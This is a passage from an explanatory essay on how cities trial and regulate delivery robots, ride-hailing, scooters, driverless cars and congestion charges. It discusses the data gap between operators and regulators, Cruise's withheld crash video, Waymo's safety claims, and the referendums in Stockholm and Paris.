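The robots are also easy to remove, since the city does not own them and no street lighting depends on them. When Glendale, a city in Los Angeles County, paused Serve's robots after more than a year, the company moved them to nearby parts of Los Angeles. In the earlier example, the council keeps a service it would have refused because of the cost of removing it. With delivery robots, the obstacles to removal are mostly political.

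However, ending the pilot is becoming politically harder. More neighbourhoods now have restaurants and customers that use the service, and more aldermen have welcomed it. The companies have an incentive to expand before the vote, and the city has let Serve do so less than six months ahead of it. Hoodline, which uses AI to help write its articles, reports that city records show recent permit renewals, which seem to conflict with the original promise that permits would not be renewable. The council could also extend the pilot to gather more data, as British ministers have done five times with e-scooters.

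The end date does not require the city to answer the transport department's question before deciding. If the council votes without knowing how many car trips the robots replaced or how many people they hurt, members will have to rely on complaints, company figures and the views of their own wards. Chicago elects its council in February 2027, so voters will have a chance to question the candidates. The choice is still much more open than in Philadelphia, though the companies could ask the Illinois legislature to take it away from the city.

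### Pausing, refusing and starting elsewhere

Serve launched its delivery robots in Glendale in January 2025, when the city had no rules on robots and no law prohibiting them. Council members learned about the robots by seeing them. According to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*, some members did not know how many there were or who ran them. One had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking a wheelchair ramp. In spring 2026 the council voted 3–2 for a moratorium while it wrote rules. Mayor Ara Najarian called this a "knee-jerk reaction" and said that restaurants liked the robots.

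Toronto banned robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021. San Francisco banned them in 2017 but made at least one exception, for a test of Serve, a robot then owned by the delivery company Postmates, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

Culver City, which borders Los Angeles, approved a one-year delivery robot pilot on 10 August 2026. *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (Martin-Straw, 2026) reports that the vote was 3–0, with two members recused. The city planned to limit what data the companies collect and whom they share it with, and it could write those limits into an agreement before the robots started work.

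Vancouver, Canada, approved a six-month pilot for autumn 2026 in its downtown and the Kitsilano neighbourhood. Some councillors argued that the city should not repeat its past delays over ride-hailing and e-scooters. *Last-Mile Urbanism*, an essay in Spacing by the magazine's Vancouver editor, Erick Villagomez, argues that pilots make a technology seem normal, so that people stop asking whether it belongs in the city and instead discuss how to accommodate it. That describes La Spata's boundary well, but it fits Glendale less well because the council there stopped a service that had become a common sight.

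The cities differ most in what happens if councillors do nothing.

| City | How the robots got in | What the council can do | If the council does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | State authorisation | Ban them where it finds a hazard | They stay, if PennDOT renews its yearly authorisation |
| Glendale | No rule against them | Pass a moratorium, as it did | They would have stayed |
| Chicago | City pilot | Extend, change or end the pilot | They leave after May 2027 |
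| Culver City | City pilot | Extend, change or end the pilot | The permission ends after one year |
| Vancouver | City pilot | Extend, change or end the pilot | The permission ends after six months |

### The companies' case

Robot companies reasonably argue that using cars for small deliveries is wasteful. According to Martin-Straw, a Coco representative at Culver City's council meeting argued against sending a two-ton car less than a mile to deliver one burrito. Robots are electric, and fewer delivery cars would mean less traffic and pollution. Even Villagomez accepts that the robots may reduce dependence on cars.

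How much delivery robots help depends on how the food would otherwise travel. A robot that replaces a car saves fuel and road space, but one that replaces a courier on a bicycle saves neither and takes up sidewalk. The British scooter trials had the same problem, since many trips replaced a walk. Chicago's transport department was right to choose this measure, and a city could require companies to ask the delivery apps which vehicles make similar trips and report the answer.

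Starship said in 2017 that its robots could bring groceries to housebound people for a fraction of the price of existing services. Much of any saving presumably comes from paying fewer couriers, which is why a Glendale councillor and opponents of the Kansas bill worried about jobs. Coco and Serve respond that they support more than 150 jobs in the Los Angeles region.

Coco and Serve argue that their robots are safe because they are slow. The companies told CBS News that their robots in Chicago go no faster than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians, and that their teams review video of reported incidents. A collision with a slow robot is less dangerous than one with a car, but cars mostly endanger people on the road, while robots get in the way of people on the sidewalk, including some who cannot step around them. Without injury rates per delivery for both, nobody can say how far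 the safety gains on the road make up for the obstruction on the sidewalk.

### When the city earns something from the robots

Several cities are considering ways to benefit from delivery robots. In June 2026 Los Angeles told its engineering bureau to report on possible savings and on using the robots' data for "asset management" (tracking and maintaining what the city owns) (City of Los Angeles, *Adopted Budget Recommendation*, 2026). The idea is appealing because robots with cameras travel the same sidewalks every day and could record cracks like those that stopped Kiwibot in Pittsburgh, which also stop wheelchairs.

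But an engineering bureau that relies on robot footage to plan repairs would lose a tool if the council banned the robots, as San Diego's police did when the council switched off the plate readers. The bureau would also have a reason to want more cameras on the robots, although the existing ones are already in dispute. In October 2026, two class actions accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric data in Chicago, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy* (2026).

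Money can have the same effect. Glendale's council discussed raising revenue from licences even as it voted for a pause. In October, Philadelphia Councilmember Jim Harrity proposed a tax on companies whose devices do the work of people, including sidewalk robots and driverless taxis. WHYY's *Philly council member proposes tax on driverless vehicles, delivery robots* (2026) reports that the tax would make up for lost wage tax and pay for free transit passes for low-income residents. A general tax on automation may have a better chance in court than Young's surcharge because it does not single out sidewalk robots, although a company could still argue that it regulates them.

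The two proposals would also give the city opposite interests. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 100 robots each make ten deliveries a day. A charge of 50 cents per delivery would raise $182,500 a year, while a charge of $1,000 would raise nothing because the robots would leave. A city that has promised the money to bus passengers needs the robots to stay, and those passengers would have a reason to defend a service they may never use.

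A city can still charge companies for using sidewalks without depending on the revenue. It could limit the charge to the cost of inspections and repairs that the robots cause, so it would lose nothing if they left. It could also put any surplus into its general budget rather than give it to the department that evaluates the pilot.

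## Who holds the evidence from a pilot?

Chicago's council will hear from the companies that run the city's delivery robots before it decides whether the robots should stay, and it will have trouble checking their claims. Most authorities face this problem, known as data asymmetry. By the end of a pilot, the operator knows much more about the results than the authority or the public does.

From the first day of a pilot, the operator has more information than officials do, because its app or vehicles record every trip, while officials see only what happens to be on the street. The operator also chooses what to measure and may leave out harm to people who don't use the service. If an official asks for the underlying records, the company can reply that they are trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it.

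How much it matters who holds the evidence depends on who has the burden of proof. In Philadelphia, the council has to show that robots are a hazard, so missing evidence makes its case harder to prove.

### San Francisco counts the cars itself

In a February 2013 filing quoted in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* (2025), Zimride, the ride-hailing company that later became Lyft, argued that services like its own could contribute significantly to reducing urban congestion if regulators let them grow. The commission, which regulates ride-hailing in the state, could check this claim because from 2014 it required annual reports with details of each trip. But a footnote in its 2013 rules let the companies file the reports confidentially, so city planners could not see them.

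According to *Profiling Transport Network Company Activity using Big Data* (Cooper, Castiglione and colleagues, 2018), the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked Uber, Lyft and the California Public Utilities Commission for trip data and got none. It then turned to researchers at Northeastern University, who had found a way to collect the data through the apps. Uber's and Lyft's systems gave out the positions of available cars, and the researchers recorded them across the city every five seconds for six weeks in late 2016. A car disappeared from the record when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the passenger got out, so the researchers counted each gap as one trip. They removed duplicates for drivers who worked for both companies.

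SFCTA's *TNCs Today* (2017) reported more than 170,000 ride-hailing trips within the city on a typical weekday, about 12 times the number of taxi trips and 15 per cent of all vehicle trips. At peak times, ride-hailing made up 20 to 26 per cent of vehicle trips downtown and in the neighbouring South of Market district, but only 2 to 4 per cent in the south and west of the city. Ride-hailing cars drove about 570,000 miles a day, including miles without a passenger.

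The method inferred trips rather than observing them, covered only trips that stayed within the city, and provided no information on fares or why people were travelling. San Francisco told the CPUC that it had spent hundreds of staff hours and tens of thousands of dollars finding other sources of data to estimate what the companies had already reported to the state.

### Did ride-hailing slow the city down?

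The trip counts did not settle whether ride-hailing caused congestion, because San Francisco was growing anyway. Between 2010 and 2016 its population rose from 805,000 to 876,000 and its jobs from 545,000 to 703,000. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, therefore estimated what 2016 traffic would have been without Uber and Lyft.

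The researchers used the city's own traffic model, which its planners had calibrated to 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible. They gave it the actual population, jobs and road layout of 2016 to predict traffic as it would have been without ride-hailing, then compared the prediction with measured speeds on 1,450 stretches of road at up to five times of day. Traffic was slower than predicted, and the shortfall was largest where and when ride-hailing was busiest, as expected if ride-hailing made congestion worse.

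| Typical weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing (estimate) | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million | 5.56 million |
| Hours of delay | 64,863 | 79,449 | 105,377 |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |

Delay, the extra time a journey takes compared with an empty road, rose by 62 per cent. Without ride-hailing, it would have risen by 22 per cent. Each ride-hailing car on a road replaced only about 0.3 of another vehicle, so most of them were additional traffic. Stops also added to delay. A passenger takes about a minute to get in or out, but on major roads each stop disrupted the kerb lane for about 145 seconds because traffic needed time to recover.

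By these figures, ride-hailing caused 64 per cent of the added delay. An earlier SFCTA analysis, published in 2018, put its share at 51 per cent. Slides on the website of the city's transport agency, SFMTA, attribute another 24 per cent to population growth, 23 per cent to employment and 2 per cent to changes in the road network. The two analyses used much the same data, so the difference presumably comes from the modelling. Ride-hailing is the largest cause in both.

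Uber's representatives suggested that deliveries or tourism might be to blame instead. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that the growth in tourism could have added at most 1 per cent to trips within the city. They had no data to test the effect of online shopping on delivery traffic, so they could not rule it out, but to explain the results, delivery vans would have had to increase on the same streets and at the same hours as Uber and Lyft cars. Some of the researchers worked for the SFCTA, which had an interest in the answer, but the team published its processed data for others to check.

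A study by Li and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that Uber's arrival reduced congestion in American cities. Its only data on Uber was the year the company entered each metropolitan area, up to 2014, so it could not account for how many rides people took or where. Researchers without trip data have to use rough substitutes like this, and a company can then cite whichever study suits it.

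Erhardt and colleagues published their results in May 2019, more than six years after Zimride's filing. By the end of 2019, 49 states had legalised ride-hailing.

### Twelve years to open the reports

San Francisco also tried to get the official reports. Its city attorney subpoenaed Uber's filings for 2013 to 2017 as part of an investigation into illegal parking, congestion and safety hazards, as Justia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Uber Technologies, Inc* describes. In 2019 an appeal court found the filings relevant to the investigation. In 2020 the CPUC reversed its policy and made new reports public unless a company could justify secrecy item by item. Uber and Lyft responded with "sweeping requests for confidential treatment", according to SFCTA's *Introduction and purpose*, the first chapter of a 2023 study of the reports.

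SFCTA's *Reporting Compliance & Integrity* also measured how much of the required public information the companies' reports contained. Uber's 2020 reports contained more than 99.99 per cent of it and Lyft's 36 per cent. A year later, Uber's figure had fallen to 28 per cent and Lyft's to 30 per cent. The SFCTA concluded that the reports could not establish even the number of trips taken. This also made it harder to check the revenue from the ride-hailing tax that San Francisco voters approved in 2019.

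The reports showed that half of all requests for wheelchair-accessible rides in California went unfulfilled. They also showed 30 times as many assaults and harassments per trip on Lyft as on Uber. The SFCTA suspected that the companies were recording incidents differently, which is a problem whenever operators define their own measures. Uber had made a similar point to the CPUC, arguing that publishing its disciplinary records might make a strict company seem to have worse drivers than a lax one. The CPUC rejected this objection as vague. It has some force, but as an argument for common definitions rather than secrecy.

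On 28 August 2025, twelve years after first promising the companies confidentiality, the CPUC ruled on the reports for 2021 to 2024. It accepted that the trip data met the definition of a trade secret, since the companies had kept the data secret and competitors would find it valuable. Lyft had supported its claim by pointing out that San Francisco would save money if it had the data. But California does not exempt a trade secret from disclosure if secrecy would "work injustice", and the CPUC decided that cities' need to study traffic, safety and unequal service outweighed the companies' interest in secrecy. It ordered the companies to publish the reports with times rounded to the nearest half-hour and without drivers' names or exact coordinates. From the 2025 reports onward, companies can request secrecy only for new kinds of information.

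### Los Angeles tracks every scooter

Under a pilot programme that Los Angeles adopted in 2018, scooter companies could get a permit only if they disclosed the location of every scooter in real time, according to Gonzalez (2023), in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Dep't of Transp*. The companies sent the data through the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a standard format that lets a city's computers query a company's fleet directly. LAist reported that the city collected the start, end and route of each trip.

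This nearly eliminated the information gap between city and operator. GMSR's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation*, an account by a law firm that supported the city in court, says that such data help cities regulate their streets and decide what infrastructure they need. A city with this feed does not have to take a company's word that it has kept to its fleet cap.

But the city now held detailed records of where people had been. The data included no names, but they traced routes to within a few feet, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. The ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* gives the example of a trip that begins at a home and ends at a therapist's office. Anyone who knows who lives in the home can guess who visited the therapist.

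In June 2020 the EFF and the local branch of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued on behalf of Justin Sanchez and Eric Alejo. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2021. *Clinic Files Technologists’ Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case* (Albert, 2021) reports that seven technologists, planners and privacy researchers then told the appeal court that the judge had been wrong to treat the data as anonymous. The court upheld the dismissal in 2022 (Hurwitz, *Justin Sanchez v. LADOT*), reasoning that the rider had knowingly given his location to the scooter company each time he rented a scooter, so he could not reasonably expect it to stay private. Law Street Media's *9th Cir* adds that the state's electronic privacy law did not give him a right to sue either.

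The ruling settled whether the city could collect the data, but riders still lose some privacy. Anyone who rents a scooter has to share its location with the company, and may not realise that the city also receives it. A detailed archive also makes it tempting to use the data for new purposes, as happened with San Diego's streetlight footage. Lyft made a similar privacy argument to the CPUC, warning that a suspicious spouse could use published trip data to follow a partner. The CPUC found this speculative and pointed to its safeguards.

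| | California's public ride-hailing reports | Los Angeles scooter data |
|---|---|---|
| Place | ZIP code, census tract and census block | Route to within a few feet |
| Time | Nearest half-hour | Real time |
| Who receives the data | Anyone | The city |

The CPUC reasoned that nobody could tell from a ZIP code whether a passenger had visited a sensitive place. But its decision also lists the census block as a public field, and in a dense city a census block can be a single street block, so the safeguards may be weaker than the ZIP code example suggests.

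A city can reduce the privacy risk by collecting only the detail it needs to answer its question. To find scooters that block a sidewalk, officials need the exact positions of parked scooters but not riders' routes. To find out whether scooters serve poorer districts, they need only monthly totals for each district. An independent researcher could hold the full records and give the city the answers. But officials cannot always predict what they will need to know, and they cannot recover records that nobody kept.

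### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, wider permission to operate in San Francisco. On 2 October a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. A CPUC staff member asked Cruise for information, including video, on 5 October and received the video on 19 October. It showed that the car kept driving after the collision before it stopped. The staff member declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had never volunteered the footage.

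California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise on 24 October for failing to cooperate with the investigation, according to The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled its vehicles. Regulators could end the service 22 days after the crash because Cruise needed a permit to operate it.

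The penalties for withholding the information were small. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle, and the CPUC asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had not disclosed the full details. Cruise paid the larger sum, the maximum allowed, and agreed to send state and federal regulators reports on future collisions (Carrier Management, 2024). At that daily rate, hiding the details for a year would have cost about $2.7 million, much less than the $8 million that SFist (2024) says Cruise paid the injured woman. The federal road safety agency fined Cruise another $1.5 million (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Losing its permit cost Cruise far more than the fines, but it lost the permit only because regulators found out.

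The CPUC also rejected calls for an independent investigation. Cities still have little information of their own about driverless taxis because they depend on the state for it. SFCTA's *Conclusions* found that companies were redacting their public reports on driverless cars much as Uber and Lyft had done.

### Waymo's safety figures and the freeway ban

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its own comparisons with human drivers. In September 2026 it reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The figure covers 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026).

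Those numbers imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, against about 1,026 expected from human drivers. The first number is a count, but the second is an estimate, and the 82 per cent reduction depends on it. Even if Waymo had overstated the human figure by a factor of two, the reduction would still be 64 per cent. An independent study by the IIHS, an American road safety institute, found a similar difference over roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Even so, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is strong.

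On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's self-driving cars from California's freeways. That month three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company paused its freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas.

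The ban is compatible with the 82 per cent figure, which is based on injury crashes. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't add to that count, however much it frightens the road crew. An average over 271 million miles is also a poor guide to rare situations such as night-time freeway closures. Waymo chose a sensible measure for comparing its cars with human drivers overall, but the DMV needed to know how the cars behave around construction workers.

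The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrections work. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the data, the opposite of the arrangement in Philadelphia.

### When pilot data can answer a question

Even an authority that receives every record can learn little from a badly designed pilot. It first needs a baseline, a measurement taken before the service began. Bird's David Estrada argued that a surprise launch gives a city data, but it also prevents the city from measuring the street beforehand. San Francisco could look back to 2010 only because INRIX, a company that sells traffic data, had kept its old speed records. Nobody keeps a similar archive of how easily people in wheelchairs could use a sidewalk.

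It also needs a comparison group, because a baseline alone can mislead. Somebody who compared San Francisco in 2010 and 2016 might have blamed ride-hailing for the whole 62 per cent rise in delay. Erhardt and colleagues needed an elaborate model to separate the causes, since Uber and Lyft were operating all over the city. A pilot that covers only some neighbourhoods makes this easier:

effect of the pilot = change where it runs − change where it does not.

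Suppose that complaints about blocked sidewalks rise from 40 to 70 a month in neighbourhoods with robots, and from 40 to 55 in similar neighbourhoods without them. The robots account for 15 of the 30 extra complaints. This estimate holds only if complaints would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the robots. If the company picks the neighbourhoods, it will probably choose busy ones with many restaurants, so the city should choose them, preferably at random.

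The authority should set the measures before the pilot starts. Suppose a service has no effect, and the operator tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing to improve through luck. The chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so an operator that picks its measure afterwards could report an improvement more often than not. A permit can prevent this by stating what counts as an incident, who does the counting and which result would end the service.

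The authority also has to check that the pilot is large enough for the measure it has chosen. London's rental scooters recently had about one serious injury in every 140,000 trips. A pilot of 100,000 trips with the same risk would have roughly an even chance of recording no serious injuries, so the authority would learn very little about safety if it recorded none. It could still use the pilot to measure how many trips replaced a car journey or how often scooters blocked the pavement.

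## Can a trial leave the public a real choice?

A city can learn from good measurements how a service performs, but somebody still has to decide whether the city wants it. People who have used a service may judge it better than people who have only read about it. If so, a trial improves the public's choice, and even a launch without permission might improve it.

### The case for launching first

The law professor Michael Kang defends such launches in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), an essay on the companies that Barry and Pollman call regulatory entrepreneurs. He argues that if Uber had obeyed San Francisco's early order to stop, most people would never have ordered a car through an app or had a view on whether the law should allow it. Because Uber carried on, people could try the service, and officials had to take their reaction into account. Kang calls this a "quasi-referendum".

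A launch can also expose laws that have outlived their purpose. American cities began limiting taxi numbers in the 1930s, when they had too many cabs. The limits later protected taxi owners from competition, and few voters knew about them. In Miami-Dade County, anyone who wanted a hired car other than a taxi had to book at least an hour ahead and pay a high minimum fare. Few people had reason to question that rule until Uber ignored it. In 2016 the county removed much of its regulation of both taxis and ride-hailing. In New York, the price of a taxi medallion fell from over $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016, which suggests how much the shortage was worth to the owners.

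Companies that launch first do not always win. Bird and Lime copied Uber's tactics in Santa Monica, shutting down their scooters and urging riders to email officials, but the public was divided about scooters and the companies had no drivers to speak up on their behalf. Airbnb lost support in New York as residents came to blame it for higher rents and noisy neighbours, and the city began strictly enforcing its limits on short lets. Kang takes this as a sign that the process works, because people tried the service, learned about its drawbacks and changed their minds.

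But nobody formally votes in a quasi-referendum, and the users whom a company rallies through its app are more likely to be heard than the scattered people who bear the burden. Abbey Stemler had already warned, in *Platform Advocacy and the Threat to Deliberative Democracy*, that platforms exploit irrational behaviour as well as asking their users for support. Kang himself objects that the taxi limits spread their costs thinly over passengers, but ride-hailing spreads the burden of extra traffic just as thinly. New York's turn against Airbnb shows that scattered people do sometimes notice such burdens, though it took years.

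Austin, Texas, voted on its ride-hailing rules in 2016. Uber and Lyft lost by 56 to 44 per cent and left the city, and surveys found that most residents had little trouble without them. The state legislature later overrode Austin's rules in the companies' favour. Kang mentions this only in a footnote, but it weakens his case, because the legislature undid a clear decision by voters who had lived with the service.

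Experience with a technology could still improve people's judgement of it, even if a company's launch is a poor way to seek that judgement. Stockholm is a better test because a government ran the trial there, ended it on a set date and then held a citywide referendum.

### Stockholm switches its charge off

A congestion charge is a fee for driving on busy roads at busy times. Before Stockholm's 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic leader, Annika Billström, promised that there would be no road tolls in the next term. She broke that promise after the Green party demanded a trial of congestion charging in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government and her national party pressed her to accept. Opponents called for a referendum, confident that they would win. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, considers it crucial that the vote came after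 the trial.

From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid between €1 and €2 each time they crossed a ring of 18 charging points around inner Stockholm on weekdays, up to €6 a day. The aim was to cut traffic across the ring by 10 to 15 per cent (Eliasson 2014, *The Stockholm congestion charges*). Traffic fell by about 22 per cent, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent.

Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, followed the traffic month by month. Traffic was 28 per cent below the previous year's level in January, when drivers seem to have overreacted, and 20 to 22 per cent below from March to June. When the charge stopped, traffic rose again but stayed 5 to 10 per cent below its 2005 level, apparently because some drivers had found alternatives they preferred. The charge returned in August 2007, and traffic that month was again 21 per cent below its 2005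 level. Because Stockholm switched the charge on, off and on again, it could see the effect without the kind of model that San Francisco needed for ride-hailing.

Opinion moved almost as sharply. The figures below leave out undecided people and blank votes.

| Date | State of the charge | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | On trial | 53% |
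| September 2006 (referendum) | Switched off | 53% |
| December 2007 | Permanent | 65% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

The referendum was only consultative (Hansson 2014, *Congestion tax in Sweden*), but the parties had promised to follow it. A centre-right coalition that had opposed the charge won power in the city and nationally on the same day, and kept the promise. It then set aside the revenue for a new road around Stockholm, and soon no party wanted to abolish the charge.

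Everyone on the city's electoral roll could vote, including people who never drove. But the result did not include the suburbs, whose residents also paid the charge. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, and the charge would have lost if all the votes had been added together. Eliasson answers that the suburban votes were a skewed sample, because only municipalities with centre-right majorities and hostile opinion polls held referendums. People living inside the ring also paid more on average than people outside it. Both arguments are reasonable, but the result depended on where officials drew the boundary of the electorate.

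### Did people learn something or get used to it?

The obvious explanation for the change is that Stockholmers saw the queues shrink. Jos Dings, director of the campaign group Transport & Environment, gave this explanation in the group's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, and some evidence supports it. Winslott Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues (2009) report in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* that almost half the respondents in a county-wide survey said the trial had changed their attitude, mostly for the better. The charge also won more votes in districts that saved more travel time or paid less in charges.

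Eliasson's comparison of six surveys from 2004 to 2011 suggests otherwise. People's beliefs about the charge's effect on congestion became only slightly more positive in 2006 and had returned to roughly their 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid, it rose from 15 to 53 per cent. The changes drivers reported accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in car trips, so drivers did not notice most of their own response.

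Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced a similar charge in 2013. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, found that opinion there became more favourable mainly because of status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place, and not at all because benefits exceeded expectations. Hess and Börjesson (2019) compared four cities in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* and reached much the same conclusion.

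Status quo bias can reverse a vote even if nobody learns anything. Suppose a charge costs a driver 10 a week and saves her time worth 8, and she feels a loss one and a half times as strongly as a gain. Before the charge starts, she compares a gain of 8 with a loss that feels like 15, so she votes against it. Once she is used to the charge, she compares getting back 10 with losing time that feels worth 12, so she votes to keep it. Her vote changes this way whenever she weighs losses more than 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as heavily as gains. In the earlier town council example, a trial changed the answer because the service was costly to remove, but here the answer changes even though removal costs nothing.

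A vote held before a trial is also biased, because people's attachment to the status quo then favours refusal. Edinburgh asked its residents about a congestion charge before trying one, and a clear majority rejected it. Nobody can say whether they were wiser than the Stockholmers or just attached to a different status quo. But Eliasson finds it troubling to advise politicians to impose unpopular policies because voters will like them afterwards, and he asks what that would mean for democracy. A company that launches a product without permission and waits for people to get used to it raises the same problem.

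Stockholm held its referendum some seven weeks after the charge was switched off. If people simply liked whatever was in place, support should have dropped by then. The April survey covered the whole county, and support in the city tended to be about three points higher, so it was probably around 56 per cent there in April, compared with 53 per cent in the referendum. A difference that small could be due to chance in a survey of 1,600 people. Most of the support outlasted the charge, which suggests that people had learned something, although seven weeks that included the summer holidays may have been too short for them to lose the habit.

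The rise to 65 per cent by the end of 2007 looks more like habit, because belief in the charge's benefits did not increase. But by then the charge had won a vote, all the parties accepted it, and its revenue would pay for a road. Eliasson thinks that people had stopped seeing it as a moral attack on drivers and begun to treat it as an ordinary technical measure.

None of the six surveys was done in the year when the charge was off, which would have been the best time to ask. A city that wanted to know why opinion had moved could collect four kinds of data.

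| What to measure | If people learned from the trial | If people got used to it |
|---|---|---|
| The same people's support before, during and several months after the trial | Stays high after the switch-off | Drifts back towards its old level |
| Support among a random half of respondents who see the measured results, and among the other half | Differs between the halves | Is about the same in both |
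| Support where the trial worked well and where it worked badly | Rises only where it worked well | Rises in both |
| Beliefs about the effects, alongside support | Change together | Support changes alone |

Sweden's congestion charges cut traffic by 12 per cent in Gothenburg and 22 per cent in Stockholm, according to *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (Börjesson, 2017). Support rose in both cities after the charges were introduced, which fits people getting used to them better than people learning about their effects. Support fell in both cities after the authorities raised the charges, which also fits habit, since people were not used to the higher charge.

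Even people who were only getting used to the charge may have learned that it was easier to live with than they had feared. Surveys about traffic would not measure this kind of learning. Eliasson doubts that it explains much of the change in opinion, because support also rose among people who never paid.

### Paris votes its scooters out

Paris let rental scooters onto its streets in 2018. By early 2023, three companies, Lime, Dott and Tier, had about 15,000 there under contracts that ran until the end of August, according to NPR's *Parisians overwhelmingly vote to expel e-scooters from their streets* (2023). Mayor Anne Hidalgo wanted them gone. In January she announced what she called a "public consultation", according to DW's *Paris to ban e-scooters, despite tiny voter turnout* (2023). It was the city's first vote of this kind.

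On 2 April 2023, Paris asked 1,382,322 registered voters whether they were for or against self-service scooters in the city. City of Paris' *Votation du 2 avril 2023* (2023) describes the vote as consultative. Future Transport-News' *89.03% of voters in Paris opt to ban shared e-scooters* reports that 103,084 people, or 7.5 per cent of those registered, voted at 203 polling stations, and that 89 per cent of the votes were against the scooters. The ban won in both left-wing and right-wing districts.

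In a joint statement, the scooter companies said that "very restrictive voting methods" had produced a turnout "heavily skewed towards older age groups" (Los Angeles Times, *Parisians vote overwhelmingly to banish for-hire electric scooters*, 2023). Voters had to go to a polling station in person, on the day of the Paris marathon, and the city had refused to allow online voting. The transport minister, Clément Beaune, called the vote "a massive democratic flop", according to Travel Tomorrow. Walt (2023), in *The city that pioneered electric scooters will take them off the street*, reports the complaint that the city had held no hearings and offered only a yes-or-no choice. A middle option, such as fewer scooters and stricter parking, might have won.

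The companies had an interest in this account, but they were right that the result is weak evidence of what non-voters wanted. Only about 6.6 per cent of the electorate voted for the ban. With full turnout, the scooters would have survived if just over 53 per cent of non-voters had supported them. That is possible, but nobody knows how non-voters would have voted.

The result also shows how weak a constituency of users can be. The companies counted 400,000 users a month, according to New Mobility News' *Parisians vote against use of shared e-scooters* (2023), but only about 11,000 people voted to keep the scooters. Many users could not vote, including tourists, with whom the scooters were popular. Others presumably did not care enough to go to a polling station on a Sunday. Uber riders could sign a petition during a ride, but voting in Paris took as much effort for scooter riders as for pedestrians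 who had tripped over a scooter. The vote finally gave a say to the scattered people whom the scooters had harmed or inconvenienced, and those who felt strongly turned out.

DW's *Paris bids rental e-scooters 'adieu'* (2023) reports that the city's ban on rental e-scooters took effect on 1 September 2023. The ban did not cover private scooters. Sylvain Maillard, a member of parliament for Paris, objected that only people who could afford to buy a scooter would now be able to ride one, and that the city had set one generation against another.

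Rental scooters' exit from Paris may not be permanent. Copenhagen banned them in October 2020 and later readmitted them under rules that required helmets and designated parking and barred parking in the city centre. Paris could do the same. Companies would then need the city's approval before putting scooters on the street, which would leave Paris in a stronger position than it had in 2018.

### Quayside had nothing to remove

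Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned to build Quayside, a district equipped with sensors, on Toronto's waterfront. The city considered the plan before anything was built. Karvonen, Cook and Haarstad (2020), in *Urban Planning and the Smart City*, introduce two studies of the project. Constance Carr and Markus Hesse call digital infrastructure a potential Trojan horse and argue that city governments are vulnerable to large companies. Kevin Morgan and Brian Webb find that protests by citizens forced the public authority in charge to rethink its role. In May 2020, two months after the studies came out, Sidewalk Labs withdrew, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

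The protesters cannot claim all the credit, since the company gave a different reason for leaving. It might have left without any protest, or it might have stayed through the pandemic if the authority had been more welcoming. The project was easy to end because Quayside had no residents who relied on its services and no street lighting wired to its sensors. In the same year, San Diego could not switch off its streetlight cameras without darkening its streets. If Sidewalk Labs had withdrawn after people had moved in, Toronto would have had to run the systems itself, find another company or remove them.

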